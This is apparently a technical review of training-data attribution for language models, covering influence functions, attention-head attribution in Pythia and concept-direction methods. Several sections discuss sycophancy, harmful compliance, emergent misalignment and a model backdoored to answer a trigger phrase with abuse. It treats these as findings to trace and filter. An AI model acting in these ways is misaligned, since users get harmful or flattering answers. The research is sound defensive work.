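*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* tested Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two chat models with about 7 billion weights each, after fine-tuning with LoRA. For each test example, the researchers checked whether the training example with the highest influence came from the right group, such as harmful requests or sentences with the same emotion. They tried the plain inner product of gradients, an iterative solver and DataInf, a low-compute approximation designed for LoRA, but not EK-FAC. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best of the three influence methods and for a simple alternative that picks the training example with the most similar hidden state.

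| Task | Llama2, influence | Llama2, hidden state | Mistral, influence | Mistral, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (20 of 40 examples) | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful requests (20 of 250 examples) | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotion (5 groups) | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Changing sentences (10 groups) | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic (10 groups) | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
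| Hidden triggers (5 triggers) | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

Membership of the same group is a poor test of whether a training example influenced the model, and it favours hidden-state similarity. A sad sentence will have a hidden state similar to those of other sad sentences whether or not training on them changed the model. In the CLIP experiment, the nearest neighbours mattered much less than the examples that TRAK chose. The researchers found that models fine-tuned only on the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity did better on the emotion and sentence tasks. But this shows which examples make a good training set, and a set with the right mixture of groups would have an advantage.

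The result for harmful requests is harder to dismiss because the harmful fine-tuning examples are known to be the cause. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included 20 harmful ones. Yet with 20 harmful examples among 250, the influence methods did no better on Llama2 than picking an example at random, which would be right 8% of the time.

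The researchers give three reasons for the failures. The first is approximation error, which they attribute to damping. A LoRA model's Hessian has little or no curvature in most directions, so the damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the influence score becomes an inner product of gradients. This fits their results, in which the iterative solver and the plain inner product were often within a percentage point of each other. But low rank alone does not make $I/\lambda$ a good approximation for the influence score. The Gauss-Newton matrix is built from the gradients of the model's outputs on the training data, so the training gradients lie in the directions where it has curvature. If the curvature in such a direction is 10 and the damping is 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1, but $I/\lambda$ gives 10. The approximation is good only if the damping is large compared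 with the curvature in these directions.

The second reason is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods had poor accuracy that varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, while hidden-state similarity remained highly accurate. A related problem may be that once a model has memorised its 20 harmful examples, their gradients are close to zero.

The third, which the researchers consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Llama2's weights moved by the same distance, 0.13, whether it trained on harmless or harmful data, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This is a good argument against judging an example by how far it moves the weights. It is a weaker argument against the influence formula, which multiplies the movement by the gradient of the measured quantity and so can distinguish two movements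 of equal length that affect that quantity very differently.

### What influential examples have in common with the test

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining to test whether influence methods can find the sentences that taught a model a property, such as correct use of "himself" and "herself". The researchers trained one model on all the data and another on the data without any sentences that had the property. If only the first model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, the removed sentences must have taught the property. The researchers then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly.

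The experiments used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which has roughly 350 million weights, both trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The properties tested were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each test, three methods scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. One used inner products of compressed gradients, and the other two, TrackStar and K-FAC, also corrected for curvature. The eigenvalue correction was left out because it had not clearly improved the results.

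On average, the most influential sentences were relevant to the test, but they did not always have the property being tested. How many were relevant, and in what way, depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. A sentence can score highly because it shares something other than the property with the test sentence, such as a name or a common phrase. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an almost identical incorrect one, which cancels most of the effect of what the two share. The same subtraction would work for a concept direction, given pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept.

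The test covers pre-training and shows the effect of removing thousands of sentences together, so it can't confirm the score of any single sentence. It also doesn't cover the largest models. For those, Sindlinger and colleagues cite an EK-FAC study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

### More accurate inverses and the role of damping

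Poor results could come from the influence formula or from a poor approximation to the inverse curvature matrix it uses. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by improving the approximation. Its method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it repeatedly. Each step multiplies the current answer by an estimate of the true curvature, compares the result with the target and uses the EK-FAC inverse to reduce the difference.

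Suppose a model has a single weight whose true curvature is 4, EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 5, and the target is 1. The correct answer is $1/4 = 0.25$, but EK-FAC gives $1/5 = 0.2$. Multiplying 0.2 by the true curvature gives 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target. Adding $0.2/5$ brings the answer to 0.24, and repeating the correction brings it to 0.248. For a real network, an iterative solver without EK-FAC may need thousands of steps, while ASTRA needed hundreds.

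With the better inverse, Wang and colleagues report linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models. On a convolutional network, a type that fits EK-FAC's assumptions badly, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. So part of the poor record of influence functions comes from inaccurate inverses rather than the formula. The better inverse also increased the benefit of averaging over models.

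Wang and colleagues traced much of the benefit to directions of low curvature. Heavy damping and stopping a solver early both suppress these directions, which contribute a lot to an accurate inverse. Bao and colleagues saw a similar effect on BLOOMZ-560m, where raising the damping from 0.000001 to 0.0001 removed most of the advantage of the influence formulas over plain gradient inner products. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of its average curvature, so directions with curvature far below that level all get about the same weight.

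The smallest workable damping is not necessarily the best for a fine-tuned model, though, because damping can also represent the limited length of training, as the SOURCE method showed. A more accurate inverse with much lighter damping would describe a model trained for far longer than the real one.

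## Tracing attention heads to training data in Pythia

Chen and colleagues' mechanistic data attribution method applies influence functions to a single component of a language model, such as an attention head, using gradients and curvature for that component's weights alone. They tested the method's rankings of training samples by retraining small Pythia models with the highest-ranked samples deleted or duplicated.

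### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with a key vector for that token and for every earlier one. The comparisons give attention weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the current token's hidden state. Each head therefore has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output.

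An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a document mentions "Ada Byron" and "Ada" later appears again, the head raises the logit of "Byron" as the next token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes how this depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each hidden state, so the hidden state at "Byron" records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head's query matches this record, and the head attends to "Byron".

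The usual way to find induction heads is the prefix-matching score, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used to show where they form in models of different sizes. The test text is a sequence of random tokens $r_1 \dots r_s$ followed by $r_1 \dots r_{s-1}$, so nothing the model knows about language helps to predict it. If $A_{j,k}$ is the attention weight from position $j$ to position $k$, the score is

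$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

In the sequence K R T K R, an induction head should attend to the first R when it reaches the second K, and to T when it reaches the second R. If the two attention weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the head's score is their average, 0.8. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, although some reached 0.98.

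Induction heads are a convenient test case because they form suddenly, early in pre-training. In Pythia-14M, most of the rise in the score happens between training steps 1,200 and 2,000. The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to capture this, so Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch and saved them more often. They analysed only the training steps around the rise, stopping when the score reached about 0.4 to 0.5.

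### Influence restricted to one head

Let $u$ stand for the weights of the chosen head and $\hat w$ for all the model's weights at a checkpoint in the window. The method has three stages:

1. Estimate the curvature matrix $H_u$ for the head's weights alone, using EK-FAC and a sample of the training text.
2. Compute the gradient of the measured quantity $M_u$ with respect to $u$, and multiply it by the inverse of $H_u$.
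3. Take the inner product of the result with each training sample's loss gradient, again with respect to $u$ only.

Together, these stages give the influence of sample $z$:

$$I_u(z) = -\nabla_u M_u(\hat w)^\top H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_u L(z, \hat w).$$

A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues use $M_u$ to measure how much the head directly adds to the logit of the token it should copy. Let $a_t$ be the vector that the head adds to the hidden state at position $t$, and let $c_t$ be the output layer's weights for the correct token. $M_u$ is the average of $a_t \cdot c_t$ over random repeated sequences. The prefix-matching score depends only on where the head attends, so its gradient with respect to the head's value and output matrices is zero. When the researchers used that score instead, the selected samples had less effect on the head.

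The query and key matrices share one block of $H_u$, because attention depends on the product of the queries and keys. The value and output matrices each have their own block, and the influence score is the sum over the three blocks. A head has about 16,000 weights in Pythia-14M and about 2 million in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Scoring the training samples took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B.

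The formula fits this setting only roughly. The model is early in pre-training and changing quickly, far from the minimum that the derivation assumes. The experiments also delete many samples and then train for hundreds of steps, a much larger change than the small adjustment the formula describes. Retraining is therefore the only way to tell whether the ranking is useful.

### Deleting and duplicating influential samples

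For Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues scored 1,024,000 samples, all the text from 1,000 training steps. They deleted the 100,000 with the highest influence and retrained the model. They deleted the same share, 9.8%, in all four models. In another run, they kept all the data and inserted extra copies of the same 100,000 samples at step 900, shortly before the head forms. For comparison, they also deleted or duplicated random samples.

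Deleting the influential samples made the induction head form later, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect. The effects were moderate, and no head's prefix-matching score in Pythia-14M changed by more than about 0.1.

The prefix-matching score only shows where a head attends, so they also tested whether the head affected the model's predictions. They gave the model random patterns of the form A B C, then A B again, and measured how far the logit of C fell when they set the head's output to zero. Ranking the runs by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by the prefix-matching score.

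Much of the influential text is highly repetitive. It includes LaTeX, program code and database rows, an XML file of colour settings in which long strings recur with small changes, and junk such as "Aczq" repeated many times. Such text gives the model many examples of copying, so counting repetitions might have worked as well. Chen and colleagues tested this with a control group matched to the influential samples on repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the text is). Adding the control samples had less effect than adding the influential ones, so the ranking captures more than repetition.

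The influence was spread over many samples. The scores roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about 3. If the number of samples with a given score is inversely proportional to the cube of that score across the whole range, the top 10% of samples account for about 32% of the total positive influence and the top 1% for 10%. The influence was less concentrated than in the much larger model that Grosse and colleagues studied.

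### Synthetic text based on influential samples

Chen and colleagues also generated new text with the same structure as the influential samples. They had a language model extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 highest-ranked samples for Pythia-14M and write programs to fill them in. The table gives the prefix-matching score at the end of the training interval, with and without the synthetic text.

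| Model | Synthetic samples added | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The score rose by about 0.05 in every model. In Pythia-14M, synthetic text worked better than the real influential samples at up to 50,000 samples but worse at 100,000, probably because the templates offer too little variety.

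Templates based on Pythia-160M's own influential samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than the templates from Pythia-14M did. Chen and colleagues conclude from the success of the 14M templates that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale. The result is useful for designing training data but less encouraging for attribution, because it suggests that the method identifies text that helps induction heads in general, and perhaps not the text that mattered most to the head being studied.

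For the larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, the evidence is only a list of top-ranked samples. These include tables of monthly figures, alphabetical word lists and fragments of web-page code. They often repeat a format rather than exact words, which is plausible for more capable models. But there was no retraining to confirm that these samples strengthened the heads.

### Effects that pass through other weights

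The formula takes little compute when restricted to one head's weights, but it then misses samples that affect the head indirectly. For example, an induction head can't work without a previous-token head, so a sample that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head. But that sample scores zero if it doesn't change the induction head's own weights.

The two-weight network $v \cdot u \cdot x$ from the section on LQF shows the same problem, with $u$ corresponding to the previous-token head and $v$ to the induction head. If a training example raises $u$ from 1 to 1.1, the output at $x = 1$ rises from 2 to 2.2, but an influence score restricted to $v$ does not include this change.

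Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They argue that summing influence along the whole path would make it impossible to tell which head a sample had affected, and they trace previous-token heads separately. This is reasonable if the aim is to study one head's weights. Finding everything that shaped the head's behaviour would also require differentiating $M_u$ with respect to the earlier layers' weights.

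In Pythia-14M, the samples with high influence on the chosen induction head also had high influence on the other induction heads, but about ten times less on most other heads. Adding or deleting these samples changed the other induction heads too. The ranking therefore seems to be specific to a type of head rather than to an individual head.

In Pythia-160M, one head's prefix-matching score fell by 0.26 after an intervention, while other heads grew stronger and partly took over copying. A researcher who analysed only the first head could therefore overestimate how much of its ability to copy the model had lost.

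### Whether the data changed the pace or the outcome

Deleting or duplicating the influential samples mainly changed how soon the heads formed. By the end of the runs, the heads had reached similar scores with or without these interventions. In larger models, the scores were still far below their final values when the comparison ended. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the released versions of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have prefix-matching scores of 0.869 and 0.978, compared with 0.304 and 0.508 at the end of the interval in the table above.

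Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads form once the model has seen enough helpful text, whenever that text appears. They found influential samples spread evenly over the window, with no surge before the head's sudden rise. This is weak evidence because Pythia's training data come in random order. If every sample is scored at the same checkpoint, as the published algorithm implies, we would expect an even spread whatever caused the rise. A second experiment is more convincing. It replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from early, middle or late in the window. All three replacements strengthened the head, and all did better than random samples.

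Deleting a tenth of the samples still leaves a lot of repetition in the rest. Two other experiments removed the training signal for induction much more thoroughly, and both changed the outcome. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model after changing how much individual tokens counted towards the loss. They chose the tokens with a method related to the Bayesian influence function, which measures how sensitive each attention head is to each token. Excluding the tokens most closely linked to induction from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting those tokens four times as much made the heads form earlier and become stronger, and the model often had three of them instead of one or two.

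Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights, using Pythia's settings, and left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in normal training. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

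These results make it more credible that repetitive text causes induction heads to form. They also show why deleting the top-ranked samples is a limited test. When many other samples can have the same effect, removing the most influential ones may only delay the heads' formation.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads are responsible for much of it. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on the 500th. The more negative the result, the more the model benefits from context. Deleting the influential samples made this measure worse and duplicating them improved it, and these changes tracked those in the induction heads. Chen and colleagues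 call this direct causal evidence but accept that other factors could be involved.

The interventions show that the data caused both changes, but not that one change caused the other. Repetitive text could also improve the model's use of context through other components. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the strongest induction head in Pythia-160M reduced the model's ability to complete copied text, but switching off the multilayer perceptron in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect.

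The measure itself also mostly reflects copying. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a loss on copyable tokens, the measure got worse during training. But the model could learn from examples in the prompt when the answer was not there to copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

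*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Other heads, which copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens, are responsible for tasks such as translating words. The Pythia experiments therefore support a link between induction heads and literal copying, but provide little evidence about in-context learning more broadly.

### What fine-tuning would require

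All the retraining tests concern heads that form from scratch during pre-training. To apply the method to fine-tuning, researchers must first identify a component that fine-tuning changes and define a differentiable score for what it does. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) point out in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* that the circuit responsible for behaviours such as harmful compliance or flattery is usually unknown. They therefore trace fine-tuning examples to a simple model of refusal, fitted to many internal features at once.

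The change must also come from the component's own weights. If LoRA trains only the multilayer perceptrons, every example has zero influence on an attention head's weights. The head may still behave differently because the hidden states it receives have changed. A simple check is to copy the head's fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model. If the head then behaves as it does in the fine-tuned model, the restriction is probably safe.

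The choice of checkpoint also matters. Chen and colleagues computed influence while the head was forming. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that one sample's influence on another can peak or change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. Scores computed only at the end of fine-tuning could therefore miss examples that mattered earlier. Saving several checkpoints would help, and is practical when the run is short. How quickly a component develops also matters more in a short run, because training may stop before the component forms.

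Finally, the ranking has to predict what happens when examples are removed, and recent evidence is discouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. It fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had a much larger and more consistent effect than rewriting those of random examples. The ranking therefore identified examples where a change would matter, but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them. The scores measured influence on the model's responses, so scores for a single head might predict the effect of deletion better.

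In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours by deleting the examples most responsible for each. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and several other methods, but deleting the top 10% was generally no better than deleting random examples, except for refusal. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours and that fine-tuning only brought them out.

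The same could be true of attention heads. If fine-tuning makes more use of an existing head, the examples that formed the head are in the pre-training data. Finding them would require a method that covers both stages of training, such as Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula.

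## Tracing concept directions to fine-tuning data

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, ranks fine-tuning examples by how far they push a model's hidden states along a concept direction. Users don't need to know in advance which attention head or layer produces a behaviour, because the projection onto the direction can respond to any weight at or below the direction's layer. Retraining experiments show that the ranking can find examples that make a model behave badly. Because the method keeps the direction fixed, it doesn't measure whether those examples also changed how the model represents the concept.

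### Probe directions and SAE features

For a linear probe with direction $v$, the measured quantity is the projection $v^\top h(x; w)$ on a test text $x$, and its gradient is $J(x)^\top v$. As in the background section, the influence of training example $z$ at the fine-tuned weights $\hat w$ is

$$I_v(z) = -v^\top J(x)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, \hat w).$$

The formula that Kowal and colleagues print lacks the minus sign, so a literal implementation would turn the ranking upside down.

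A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another source of directions. It is a network trained to rewrite hidden states as sparse combinations of features that people can often interpret. In a common design, the activation of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \max\big(0,\; e_j^\top h(x; w) + c_j\big),$$

where $e_j$ contains the feature's encoder weights and $c_j$ is a constant. While the feature is active, its gradient is $J(x)^\top e_j$, and it behaves like a probe with direction $e_j$. While it is inactive, the gradient is zero and so is the influence of every training example. If fine-tuning had switched the feature off for this text, the formula could not identify the examples responsible. Kowal and colleagues' derivation uses the plain projection for both kinds of direction, which avoids the problem because a projection has a gradient whether or not the feature is active.

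The method still needs a test text, so Kowal and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model questions, had another language model score the answers for the trait, and averaged the gradients over the five highest-scoring answers. Using only the top answer made little difference. They approximated the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC and used only the attention layers' weights, which took less memory than the multilayer perceptrons and gave similar results.

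### Why one test response can favour surface wording

When the measured quantity is the loss on a particular response, every phrase in the response affects the ranking, even phrases unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 in the weights that affect malice and 3 in the weights that affect legal vocabulary. If the curvature is the same in both sets of weights, and a harmless training example about contract law has as large a gradient as a malicious one on another subject, the harmless example will score three times as high. If the gradient of the projection has components of 1 and 0.2 instead, the malicious example will score five times as high.

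Kowal and colleagues found this pattern in a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer encourages violence but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech. To see what kind of training text had influenced it, they grouped the training examples by the SAE features active in them and added up the influence of each group. The groups with the most influence on the response concerned subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food. The groups with the most influence on an "evil" direction concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of that influence came from the malicious training examples.

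They also report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but that comparison means little because one score predicts a change in loss and the other a change in a projection. Their retraining experiments are better evidence. Removing the groups of examples that Concept Influence ranked highest from the training data affected the trait more than removing those chosen by influence on the response. The difference was largest when they removed between a quarter and four-fifths of the data.

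Using a concept direction reduces the effect of surface wording but does not eliminate it. The Jacobian $J(x)$ still depends on the test text, and the direction can reflect vocabulary if the texts used to find it differ in wording as well as in the concept.

### Cheaper scores and what they leave out

Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues simplify its formula in four steps to get two scores that need no gradients. Let the training example $z$ consist of a prompt $x_i$ and a response $y_i$.

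1. Replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. The influence becomes $-v^\top J(x) J(z)^\top \nabla_h L(z)$, where the last term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. This leaves out the curvature, and with it the resistance of the other training examples.
2. Replace $J(x) J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix too. This product is a neural tangent kernel for hidden states. It measures how much a push on the hidden state for the training text also moves the hidden state for the test text. What remains, $-v^\top \nabla_h L(z)$, does not depend on the test text at all.
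3. Replace the gradient with a difference between two hidden states, $v^\top [h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y'_i)]$, where $y'_i$ is the response that the model itself gives before fine-tuning. This score is Projection Difference, which earlier work on persona vectors (directions for character traits) had already used.
4. Drop the model's own response, which leaves $v^\top h(x_i, y_i)$. This is Vector Filter, the projection of the training example itself.

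The second step, which replaces the kernel with the identity, can get the direction of an effect wrong. In the two-weight network from the section on LQF, the kernel of the hidden state for the inputs 1 and −1 is −1. A training step that raises the hidden state at −1 therefore lowers it at 1, but the approximation predicts a rise at 1.

The third step is closer to an analogy than an approximation. The loss gradient pushes the hidden state towards values that make the training response more likely, but this push need not be proportional to the difference between the hidden states for two complete responses.

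The fourth step removes the only remaining information about what the model already does. Suppose one training example is a villain's speech with a projection of 3.0, and the model's own response to the same prompt has a projection of 2.9. Another example is bad medical advice with a projection of 1.5, and the model's own response has a projection of 0.2. Vector Filter ranks the speech first, although the model would have written something similar without training on it. Projection Difference subtracts the projection of the model's own response, so it gives the speech 0.1 and the medical advice 1.3.

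The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Influence on the response | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 times |

These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real advantage of the faster scores is larger. But at this rate, Concept Influence would score five thousand examples in a little over an hour and a half. For a fine-tuning set of that size, the time saved is worthwhile only if the faster scores rank examples about as well as Concept Influence does.

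The scores do not agree closely. On three of four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and influence on the response was only 0.37 to 0.45. The two scores that take less compute were almost always closer to Concept Influence than to influence on the response. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods and these two scores measure fundamentally different notions of influence. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of the two scores as first-order approximations.

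### Retraining on misaligned data

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for one epoch on each of four datasets: extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. Each dataset was an even mix of bad and benign data. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for an "evil" trait and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

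They ranked the training examples with all four methods, removed those at the top or the bottom, and retrained. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a much more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a trait score of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave about 10.

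This tenfold rise shows that a small part of the data is enough to produce the trait, but the whole dataset is a weak baseline. Any method that picks mostly bad examples also leaves out the benign half, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Training on a random sample of the bad half would show how much the ranking adds. Kowal and colleagues observe that some bad examples have much more effect than others, so the ranking could well matter within the bad half.

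The other results are less uniform. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own response helps find the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods that use a direction beat influence on the response for both traits, but insecure code did not make this model misaligned.

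The scores that need less compute worked well when the bad data resembled the trait, as with political opinions and medical advice. On the wrong maths answers, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. This is probably because a wrong sum does not sound malicious, so its hidden state may have a small projection onto the evil direction even if training on it makes the model behave worse elsewhere. Concept Influence can detect this effect because it estimates how training on the sum changes the hidden states for the test answers.

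Rosser and Lee ran a similar test before their attempts to filter broader behaviours. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign ones. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained. Their probe score works almost the same way as Vector Filter. The activation method compares how fine-tuning moved the hidden states for a training example with how it moved them for the test questions.

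| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |

The probe did much better than EK-FAC, which measured influence on responses. This fits Kowal and colleagues' finding that projections work when the bad data resemble the behaviour, but Rosser and Lee did not test Concept Influence. A language model that only read the examples did better than every method that used the network's internals. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left about half as many misaligned answers, so counting the bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining.

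### Filtering ordinary assistant data

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on the English part of OASST1, a collection of assistant conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

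Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence on the response when very little data was kept, though within the margin of error, and better when more than 10% was kept. Since 5% of the data was enough to reach the full instruction score, most of the dataset must have been redundant for instruction following. The evil scores were also low throughout, so this is a much weaker test of attribution than the misaligned datasets. The results do suggest that the score that takes the least compute may be enough for removing openly toxic text.

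### How far projection and influence agree

Two later studies also compared influence with projection. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) worked on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its hidden states while it runs. They derived the adjustment from example texts, using EK-FAC to give more weight to the texts with more influence on the concept. The influence ranking's correlation with plain projection was only 0.32 across examples and 0.50 across layers.

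They attribute the difference to information that projections miss. But their influence scores measure a difference in log-probability between completions with and without the concept, so the two rankings differ in more than the curvature. With one steering method, the weighting cut Gemma-2-2B's share of toxic output from 9.5% to 1.8% with no loss on a test of general knowledge. The comparison was with equal weights, so it does not show that weights based on projection would have done worse.

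Luo and colleagues found a linear direction for unanswerability and projected the fine-tuning examples onto it. The most influential examples had higher projections than average, but not the highest. When the researchers instead selected the examples with the highest projections and rewrote the responses to decline, the model became barely more likely to decline unanswerable questions. Many of the original responses probably declined already, so rewriting them taught the model nothing new. Vector Filter has the same weakness, because a text with a high projection expresses the concept, but training on it may not change the model.

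### From a higher projection to a changed representation

A high Concept Influence score means that an example raises the projection onto a given direction, not that it shaped the model's representation of the concept. A persona direction describes the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data cannot have created it. The data can change how strongly the model's hidden states point along that direction, and also which direction best represents the concept.

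Let $v_0$ and $h_0$ be the direction and hidden state before fine-tuning, and $v_1$ and $h_1$ the same quantities afterwards. The projection changes by

$$v_1^\top h_1 - v_0^\top h_0 = v_0^\top (h_1 - h_0) + (v_1 - v_0)^\top h_1.$$

Concept Influence with a fixed direction covers only the first term. Suppose that the average hidden state for malicious text differs from that for benign text by (2, 0) before fine-tuning and by (1.73, 1) afterwards. The difference still has length 2, but its direction has rotated by 30 degrees. Its component along the original direction has shrunk from 2 to 1.73, so the concept seems to have weakened. The method would give a training example no credit for producing the new component of 1.

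Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured rotations of this size. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. On the test suite used for training, their AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

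This supports using a fixed direction as a detector, but a probe that still works doesn't show that the representation has stayed the same. After a 35-degree rotation, the new direction's component along the original is 82% of its length, and its perpendicular component is 57%. In the models trained on reasoning, directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation may reflect a general change in the hidden states. That training used 800,000 examples, so a short LoRA run would probably cause a smaller rotation.

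Influence functions can also be applied to the rotation. After fine-tuning, one can fit a new probe, take the part of its direction perpendicular to the old probe's direction, and compute each example's influence on the projection onto that part. It again helps to compare paired texts with and without the concept, because a projection that rises equally on every input doesn't make the model better at telling the two kinds apart.

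A probe may also track something that accompanies the concept. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A training example that strongly influences such a projection may have taught the model to react to alarming words. Retraining can show that an example changes the model's behaviour, as it did for Kowal and colleagues, but their trait scores come from the model's answers, so they don't show what the direction represents.

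One way to avoid relying on a fixed direction is to look for features that appear during fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues did this with a 33-million-weight model trained to respond with abuse to a trigger phrase. They used crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, to find features that had no close match before this training, then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated examples with the trigger from benign ones with an average precision of up to 0.946 (chance would give about 0.5). The task was easy, since a search for the trigger phrase would have found every example containing it, but the method did not require knowing the phrase.

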